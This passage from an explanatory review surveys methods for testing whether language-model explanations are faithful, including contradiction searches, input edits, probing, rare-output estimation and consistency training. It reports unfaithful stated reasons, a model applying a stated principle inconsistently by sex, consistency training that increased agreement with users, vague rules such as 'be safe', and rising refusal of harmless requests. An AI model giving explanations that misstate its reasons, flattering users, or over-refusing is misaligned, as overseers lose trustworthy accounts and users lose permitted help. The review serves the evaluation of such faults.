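| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 42.0% | 45.5% | 44.0% |

Changing the question makes a contradiction much more likely for model A but makes almost no difference for model B. A tester who ran each question once on model B would find a contradiction 44% of the time, but could not attribute the contradiction to the new question. Model B still has at least one of the two faults, because the argument also applies to two runs of the same input.

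A search makes this problem worse because it tries many inputs and keeps the ones that work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model reports no dog in 2% of runs whatever the question. A search that tries 60 questions once each has a $1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 70\%$ chance of finding at least one contradiction. The tester should therefore rerun every input that works and not count the run that found it. Running the original question 60 times also helps, because it shows how many contradictions occur without any search.

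Published tests of explanations vary in this way. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran several of these tests three times on the same 100 examples in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, and most of the scores varied considerably between runs.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ran a similar control in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). They had asked Llama 3.3 70B to edit a description of a person just enough to change its own prediction of the person's income, and most of the edits failed to change it. To check whether unstable predictions were the cause, they worded the prediction task in 50 ways and sampled the answers. They found that 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings, so chance explains few of the failures.

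### Changing what the explanation cites

If a contradiction remains after these checks, further tests can help to show whether the explanation was unfaithful or the decision was bad. One test is to change the feature that the explanation cites. If the model answered "Yes" to the animal question because of the dog, erasing the dog should change the answer to "No". If the answer stays the same and the picture contains no other animal, the explanation was probably unfaithful. Researchers ran similar tests before models could explain themselves. They removed the words that a separate algorithm had marked as important and checked whether the prediction changed, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes.

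The Husky answer is harder to test, because "No" remains correct when the poodle is removed. A tester could instead replace the poodle with a Husky. If the model still answers "No" and reports no dog, it probably misses dogs when asked this question, which suggests a bad decision. If it switches to "Yes", it probably examined the poodle too, which suggests an unfaithful explanation. The result would not be conclusive, since the model may detect a Husky more easily than a poodle when the question mentions Huskies. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) also uses edits that add what an explanation describes as missing.

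In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) did not start from the explanation. They inserted words into the input until the model changed its prediction, then counted the new explanation as unfaithful if it mentioned none of those words. They found insertions that led to unfaithful explanations for up to 37%, 52% or 59% of test instances, depending on the dataset.

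One example from Atanasova and colleagues is also a contradictory pair. The premise is "Two women having drinks at the bar", and the hypothesis is "Three women are at a bar." The model outputs contradiction and explains, "Two women are not three women." When "together" is inserted to make the hypothesis "Three women are together at a bar", the model outputs entailment and explains, "Two women are three women." The test counts the second explanation as unfaithful because it does not mention "together". But the insertion may have led the model to treat two women as three, in which case the explanation is faithful and the decision is wrong. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion can make a model rely on other parts of the input. They expect this to be rare but did not check.

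### Building an input from the stated reasons

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the same answer. For e-SNLI, they used the templates that Camburu and colleagues had collected. In one case, a model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The new input had the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model answered "entailment", so the original explanation counted as unfaithful under this test.

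They could build new inputs for only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI test set. In their table, unfaithful explanations make up 7.7% to 9.7% of the whole set, but the maximum given in their text is 14%. On ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense, the unfaithful share was 22.7% to 40.3%. One model picked "Monkeys have long necks" over a sentence about giraffes and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When this explanation replaced the giraffe sentence, the model picked the explanation as the sentence that defies common sense.

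One could run the same test on the dirt-bike pair, with the premise "The man is on a dirt bike" and the hypothesis "The man is on a motorbike". If the model outputs contradiction, it probably treats the two vehicles as different, and the error is in its decision. If it outputs entailment, "A dirt bike is not a motorbike" was probably not its reason. Jang and colleagues also tested a version of the model that received the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. It output entailment for both hypotheses, which suggests that the original model failed to apply this fact.

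The test is less useful for the Husky pair. Any competent model told only that there is no dog in the image will answer that the image contains no Husky. That answer shows that the reason would have been enough, but not that the model used it.

### Examining internal states

If changing the input doesn't settle the question, a tester with access to the weights can check whether the model's internal state contains information about the dog. Many vision-language models encode the image before they process the question, so the encoded image is the same both times. If such a model misses the dog for only one question, it must do so later, when it uses the encoded image to answer. The tester could train a simple classifier to detect, from the internal state just before the answer, whether the photograph contains a dog. If the classifier detects a dog for the animal question but not for the Husky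 question, it is more likely that the model missed the dog when answering the Husky question. If it detects a dog both times, it is more likely that the explanation is unfaithful.

However, a model can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. Activation patching tests whether information affects the answer by replacing some of the model's internal numbers with numbers from a run on another input. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". If numbers from a run on "Rome is the capital of" change the output to "Italy", they contain information about the city that the model uses. For the Husky question, the tester could replace the numbers for the poodle's part of the image with those for a Husky. If the answer changed to "Yes", that would show that the model can use the information in those numbers, which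 would suggest that its explanation was unfaithful.

Evidence from a model's internal states can also mislead. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) points to a method that was meant to read knowledge from these states but, according to later work, often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

### Is agreement evidence of faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests based on outputs measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because a model can give consistent explanations and still reach its answers in some other way. When they ran several tests on the same models, the results differed widely. For one version of LLaMA 2 on a logic task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the test. They add that a pass is provisional, because a different edit might still reveal an inconsistency.

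Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They mainly mean agreement between an explanation and the model's own answers. They consider even their own measure, which compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, a measure of self-consistency. If self-consistency instead means agreement between two explanations, it isn't necessary for faithfulness either, because the two explanations in the missed dog example are both faithful but contradict each other.

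*The Probabilities Also Matter* gives the best reply. If changing part of an input changes the output, the tester has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that part. A test can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because no one has direct access to the correct explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all current tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions.

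A test result also means little unless the change to the input was large enough to matter. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) rated changes from 0, which should not affect the answer, to 3, which clearly supports a different answer. In the datasets they examined, more than half of the altered reasoning steps rated 0 or 1, so a model that kept its answer may have been right to do so. When they changed the questions instead, models often switched answers in more than 20% of cases rated 0. The difference between the two motorbike hypotheses would also rate about 0, so their contradictory explanations may reflect sensitivity to wording.

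### Can models predict their own answers?

Some studies test explanations by asking a model what would change its answer. In the 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues, models nearly always succeeded when they could edit the input freely, but they often made extreme changes. When asked to change a house's features so that its predicted price exceeded $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest permitted value for every feature in 46% of cases. When models had to make the smallest possible edit to a person's age or education, their average success rate on income predictions fell from 97% to 36%. Agreement between a model's statements and its behaviour can therefore be easy to achieve and still provide little evidence about how the model decides.

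Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more optimistic about larger models. Across ten models, the share of edits that changed the prediction was 12 points higher with each doubling in model size. Unlike Mayne and colleagues, they did not compare the edits with the smallest ones that would have changed the prediction. They also found that asking a model to identify its key evidence first made its edits look more sensible to people but less likely to change its prediction.

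The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had other models predict how 18 recent models would answer a slightly different question, with and without the original explanation. Their score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

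where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. It ranged from 11% to 36.5%. No explanation could remove every error, because some answers vary at random. For Qwen3-32B, the score was 35.6%, and perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have raised it to 77.8%.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This advantage is small, but it is evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that models have no access to the processes behind their answers.

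But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. A search that compared only explanations would miss this conflict if the model gave a different acceptable reason the second time.

### Should models be trained to agree with themselves?

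Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train models for self-consistency directly. Ordinary training judges each response alone, so it cannot detect a fault that exists only between two responses. They propose adding a score for groups of responses to the usual training objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ the usual objective. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are consistent and −1 if they are not, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to consistency. Their best argument is that it is easier to judge whether two responses conflict than to write the right response. They also expect deception to become harder to sustain as a model has to stay consistent across more questions, including questions about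 its own behaviour.

The argument against training for consistency is that it rewards any explanations that agree, so a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague explanations or repeating the same false reason every time. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency does not guarantee honesty, and they would combine consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users.

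## What does it show when the search finds nothing?

When a search finds no contradictory explanation, there may be no input that would produce one, or the search may have missed it. Suppose that a model explains one answer about a photograph with "The shop is open", and that some other question would make it explain that the shop is closed. The two-step search can miss this contradiction in four ways:

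- The list of targets may not contain it. The original rules of Camburu and colleagues, for example, have no way to turn "open" into "closed".
- The reverse model may propose an input that doesn't work. It might suggest "Is the shop closed?" when only "Can I buy bread here now?" leads to the target.
- The model may give the reason in other words, such as "The shop has shut for the day", which exact matching rejects.
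- The search may run out of budget. Li and colleagues, for example, made Llama support more of their false answers with 75 prompts each than with 25.

These losses multiply. Take an invented model that would contradict itself on 30% of test instances if someone asked the right question. Suppose that the list covers 60% of those contradictions, the reverse model finds a working input for half of the ones on the list, and the wording matches in 70% of those cases. The search then reports a success rate of

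$$0.30 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 = 6.3\%.$$

A measured success rate depends on the search as well as on the model. A reverse model that always found a working input would double the rate to 12.6% without any change to the model under test. Similarly, WT5-base's success rate on e-SNLI rose almost sixfold when new rules for writing targets replaced the old ones.

A searcher can estimate some of the loss by trying the search on targets that certainly have a trigger input. The search by He and Glass found an input for 82.8% of such targets on one model and 65% on another. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a contradictory target has a trigger input and that it has none. If the search finds existing inputs 82.8% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to

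$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.172}{0.5 \times 0.172 + 0.5} \approx 15\%.$$

At 65%, the probability falls only to 26%. Both figures are probably too low for contradictory explanations, because the test targets were sentences the model had already produced in reply to ordinary inputs, and Liu and colleagues found such sentences easier to elicit than others.

Greedy decoding can also miss outputs that appear under sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them with greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. If a deployed assistant samples its replies, a search that used only greedy decoding provides little evidence about the assistant's rarer explanations.

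### Running every possible input

If there are few enough possible inputs, a tester can run the model on all of them. If the model uses greedy decoding and a target output never appears, then no input triggers it. He and Glass tried this on a toy task where a model reads an English word letter by letter and spells out the next word in the text. They changed a random character in half of the words because the text contained only about 10,000 different words. The vocabulary had 33 symbols and an input could have up to six, so they counted $33^6$ possible inputs, or about 1.29 billion.

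They trained two small models, one with attention and one without, and compared the outputs with four lists of targets. The table shows the share of each list that a model produced exactly.

| Targets | Number | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 10,000 | 22.3% | 9.06% |
| English words spelled backwards | 7,000 | 0.0298% | 0.0149% |
| Repetitive random strings | 18,000 | 0% | 0% |
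| Hostile phrases | 500 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for reversed words correspond to about two words for one model and one for the other. The models could not produce most ordinary words either, so if a search found no input for an ordinary word, usually none existed. The models produced many strings that are not words, such as "businesse" and "communistr", but never a hostile phrase on its own. The model without attention produced about two of the hostile phrases inside a longer output.

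The run may have been incomplete, judging by the published numbers. He and Glass report 2.5 million non-word outputs (19.81% of the total) for one model and 6.5 million (50.72%) for the other. Both imply a total of between 12 and 13 million inputs, about 1% of 1.29 billion. The counts may be misprints, but if the models ran on only 1% of the inputs, the zeros do not prove that no trigger input exists.

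Even a complete search covers only the model and inputs it tested. He and Glass concluded from the toy task that looking for hostile outputs under greedy decoding might be futile. But their later search on the model trained on film subtitles found inputs for 6.6% of the hostile sentences.

Nobody can list every hypothesis or question a person might type, since even ten words allow around $10^{40}$ combinations. But a tester can list every input in a restricted set. Filling the blank in "Is there a ___ in the image?" with each of 5,000 nouns takes 5,000 runs and gives every explanation the model produces for that set of questions about one photograph. For a multiple-choice question, 1,000 possible wrong options form 499,500 pairs, which is also manageable for a small model.

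A complete run needs no target list or reverse model, because the tester can compare the explanations with each other. A judge may still miss a contradiction, and the result applies only to the chosen questions. A model that never contradicts itself about whether things are in the image may still do so when asked what the people are doing.

### What can random testing rule out?

For inputs too numerous to list, a tester can draw some at random and put an upper limit on how often contradictions occur. Let $p$ be the unknown share of inputs that lead to one. The probability that $n$ independent draws contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

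$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 draws produce no contradiction, the upper limit on the contradiction rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 draws would all be free of contradictions less than 5% of the time.

A contradiction involves two explanations, so each draw must be a context with two questions. Asking 78 questions about one photograph gives 3,003 pairs, but these should not be counted as 3,003 draws. They are far from independent because they share questions and all concern the same image.

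The limit also holds only if the tester recognises every contradiction. If the judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. This is a realistic concern, because the judge that Zahweh and colleagues tested missed almost half of the less obvious contradictions between Wikipedia passages.

The limit holds only for the distribution the inputs came from. A test with crowd workers' questions about holiday photographs does not establish a limit for doctors' questions about X-rays. A rate of 0.1% may also be too high for a widely used system. If people ask it a million pairs of questions a day, it could contradict itself on 1,000 of them and still be within the limit.

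A failed adversarial search gives no such limit. Gibbs-enum can run a model on 500,000 inputs for a single target. If these were random draws, a failure would put the rate below 0.0006%. But the search changes one word at a time from ten starting points, so its inputs cluster in a few small regions, and their number can't be used to estimate the share of ordinary questions that would produce the target. However, an adversarial search can find an input that would turn up once in a billion random draws, which random testing would almost certainly miss.

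### Estimating the rate of very rare outputs

Random testing cannot tell a rate of one in ten billion from an even smaller one, because either way the tester sees no cases. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate such rates, using three small language models and eight kinds of random input, including strings of English words and fragments of code. Each target was a single token that the model produced with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Wu and Hilton knew the true probabilities from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, but they limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

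One approach is importance sampling, which searches for trigger inputs and then corrects for the search. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the ordinary distribution, $q(x)$ its probability under a distribution that favours trigger inputs, and $m(x)$ the token that the model outputs. Then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[m(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[m(x)=t]\right],$$

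where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a trigger input has a probability of one in a billion under $p$ and one in a thousand under $q$. It then turns up often enough to notice, but each appearance counts as only a millionth of a hit.

Wu and Hilton note that any method for finding bad inputs can become an estimator in this way, as long as one can compute the ratio $p/q$. A reverse model could in principle serve as $q$, because it assigns a probability to every input it proposes. The searcher would also need a model of what users ask, to serve as $p$. The search would then produce an estimated rate instead of only a list of examples.

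Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no trigger input. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need to find one. The best of these records the model's internal state on each sampled input and splits it into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This is accurate only to the extent that the two parts vary independently. Both approaches gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the best. But Wu and Hilton point out that, in theory, a model can have trigger inputs that no feasible search would find, even when the probability of hitting one at random is easy to calculate.

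*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a later paper on the same test, confirms that the search-based estimates often fall to zero for the rarest tokens. The paper's own method also works on internal states. It starts with a set of typical states, discards those furthest from producing the target, makes varied copies of the rest, and repeats this until some states produce the target. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If one state in ten survives each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million.

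These estimates were mostly more accurate than those from recombined states, which tend to be too high, though the two methods were nearly tied on one model. Parulekar and Liu note that an overestimate may be preferable when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. Their method depends on how well a fitted formula describes the model's typical states, and it has been tried only on single tokens in small models. It also doesn't show a tester which inputs trigger an output, only that the model sometimes gives it.

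In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also make estimates of this kind, but without access to internal states. They draw a random list of numbers and use a separate model's embeddings to convert it into a prompt, so every prompt has a defined probability. They then move in stages towards prompts that lead to more extreme responses and multiply together the shares of prompts that pass each stage. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give excessively long responses.

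The search does not require its prompts, which are strings of tokens, to resemble real questions, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually, as length does, so an exact match is unsuitable. A judge's estimate of the probability that two explanations conflict might work better, though the search could then find prompts that the judge scores wrongly.

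*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring what they are like. The methods that work on internal states only estimate frequency, while a search for a trigger input only explores what the outputs are like.

### A repair that adds facts

The difference between a failed search and a consistent model matters most when someone claims to have repaired a model. Jang and colleagues tried to make their models more consistent by adding facts from ConceptNet to the input, a method called KNOW. For each thing the context mentions, a program looks up all the facts about it in ConceptNet and scores each one. A fact scores higher if ConceptNet gives it more weight and if few of the other facts found express the same relation. The program adds the highest-scoring fact for each thing to the input as an ordinary sentence. The repair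 for image questions by Yeh and colleagues is similar, but its facts come from GPT-4o instead of a database.

Jang and colleagues applied KNOW to all their models and ran the search again:

| Model | Dataset | Success rate before | Success rate after | Relative fall | Hit rate before | Hit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.42% | 23% | 2.27% | 1.99% |
| WT5-base | e-SNLI | 12.88% | 11.45% | 11% | 1.70% | 1.19% |
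| CAGE | Cos-E | 0.42% | 0.11% | 74% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| WT5-base | Cos-E | 0.95% | 0.84% | 12% | 0.12% | 0.09% |

Every rate fell, and human ratings of the explanations stayed the same or rose slightly. The largest relative fall, for CAGE, is also the least certain because it was from four questions to one. For WT5-base on Cos-E, the fall was from nine questions to eight. Jang and colleagues mark both falls as statistically significant, but not the fall from 12.88% to 11.45%, which is about 140 test instances. This is hard to understand, since a change of one question in 950 could easily be chance.

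The search used ConceptNet to write its targets, so the repair might have worked only by giving the model the same facts that the search relied on. Jang and colleagues found that the search reused just 0.3% of the facts on e-SNLI and none on Cos-E. The added facts often had little to do with the contradiction. For example, NILE had explained one answer with "A dog is a bird", and the repair added the fact that a dog is distinct from a cat. The repaired model no longer gave the false explanation for the same hypothesis.

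### Two percentages that do not fit the table

Jang and colleagues also report that the repaired models "defended against 58% of the examples" on which the search had succeeded, and that on average 20% of the remaining contradictions were new. By these figures, 42 of every 100 original contradictions would survive and make up 80% of the new total, which would be $42/0.8 = 52.5$. That is a fall of 47.5%, much larger than three of the four falls in the table (11%, 12%, 23% and 74%).

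The two percentages cover several models, so some difference from each row is to be expected. But averaging cannot explain all of it. For a single model, let $d$ be the share of original contradictions that the repair removes and $n$ the share of the remaining ones that are new. The success rates before and after must then satisfy

$$\frac{\text{rate after}}{\text{rate before}} = \frac{1-d}{1-n}.$$

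For WT5-base on e-SNLI, this ratio is 0.889. If $d$ were 58%, more than half of the repaired model's contradictions would have to be new. If $n$ averages 20% across the four rows of the table, $d$ can average at most about 48%, however the shares vary between models. Pooling the instances doesn't help either, because WT5-base on e-SNLI accounts for most of them and its rate fell by only 11%.

The 58% may therefore count something other than test instances, such as pairs of explanations, or it may come from a subset. Jang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. The table is a better measure of the repair's effect because its rates have stated definitions, which are the same before and after the repair. In the table, the model with the most contradictions still had about nine tenths of them after the repair.

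### What does "defended" mean?

Jang and colleagues count an instance as defended if their search found a contradiction for the original model but none for the repaired one. The repaired model may no longer contradict itself about that instance, or the search may have missed a contradiction. The failures listed at the start of this section can all occur here. For example, a repair that makes the model vary the wording of its explanations more will lower the search's success rate under exact matching, even if the model contradicts itself just as often.

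The same uncertainty affects the contradictions they call new. In one, the premise describes a collie on a sandy area. For the hypothesis "The collie is standing on stone", the repaired WT5-base output entailment with the explanation "A sandy area is made of stone." The repair had added the fact that sand is related to rock, which may well have caused the mistake. But the search might have missed the same contradiction in the original model. A tester could check by running the original model on this hypothesis.

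A stronger test would adapt the search to the repaired model. The tester would train a new reverse model on the repaired model's explanations, since the old one learned how a different model responds. Jang and colleagues don't say whether they did this. The tester would also write new targets from the repaired model's explanations and try several proposed inputs for each.

An adapted search could also attack the retrieval of facts. In a published question about what would kill you first on the surface of the sun, changing a wrong option from "life on earth" to "darkness" replaced the added fact that light is energy with the fact that light is the opposite of dark. The model's explanations stayed consistent in this case. But a searcher who can influence which facts the program adds could look for options that bring in a misleading fact, as the one about rock may have been.

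To compare the two models fairly, the tester would search the original model as thoroughly as the repaired one. Otherwise, a more thorough search of the repaired model could find more contradictions and make a useful repair look harmful.

### Repairs that retrain the model

Other repairs train the model to be consistent. In explanation-consistency finetuning, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 take a question and an explanation and write related questions that the explanation should help answer. Claude 2 answered them in line with the explanation, and the team trained LLaMA-2 13B on the results. They wanted to discourage explanations such as "TV shows are typically cancelled after 3 seasons", which the model gave about one series but did not apply to others.

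They measured consistency, meaning how often the model's answers to follow-up questions matched what a reader of its explanation would expect. It rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. For reworded versions of the original questions in those seven, it rose from 73.7% to 77.1%, although it fell slightly on one dataset. When LLaMA-2 wrote its own training data, consistency on one dataset improved by 4.4% in relative terms, but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

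GPT-4 wrote the test questions in much the same way as the training questions, and Chen and colleagues did not search for inputs that would produce a contradiction. Their results are good evidence that the model became more consistent on typical follow-up questions, but they don't show how it would respond to questions chosen to expose a contradiction.

A repair can also improve the measure used in training without improving a closely related one. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained two Llama models to give explanations that depend on the same words of the input as their answers. They used two standard techniques to decide which words mattered. Training with one technique improved scores from that technique, even on other datasets, but did not improve scores from the other technique. A tester who used only the training technique to measure the repair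 would have overestimated how well it worked.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's account of its behaviour agree with what it does. The model states a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately responds to a request of that type. Several copies of the model then judge whether the response follows the rule, each from a different ethical viewpoint. Training can adjust the rule to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the rule, or both.

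To test the rules, Gemini wrote two requests for each one, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 36% of the requests that it would refuse if it followed its rules. After training that adjusted the rules, it refused 92%. Training that adjusted the behaviour rather than the rules reduced the share of harmful requests it complied with on a standard benchmark from 15.0% to 0.5%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1% to 10%.

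Gemini wrote requests to test the limits of each rule, which makes this a harder test than the follow-up questions in explanation-consistency finetuning. But it did not keep trying new requests until one made the model break the rule, as a search would. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the explanations on adversarial inputs, and expect that the method may miss rare behaviours that only show up in many samples. They also found that models tended to settle on rules as vague as "be safe", which hardly any response would contradict, so they added rewards and more structured prompts to prevent this.
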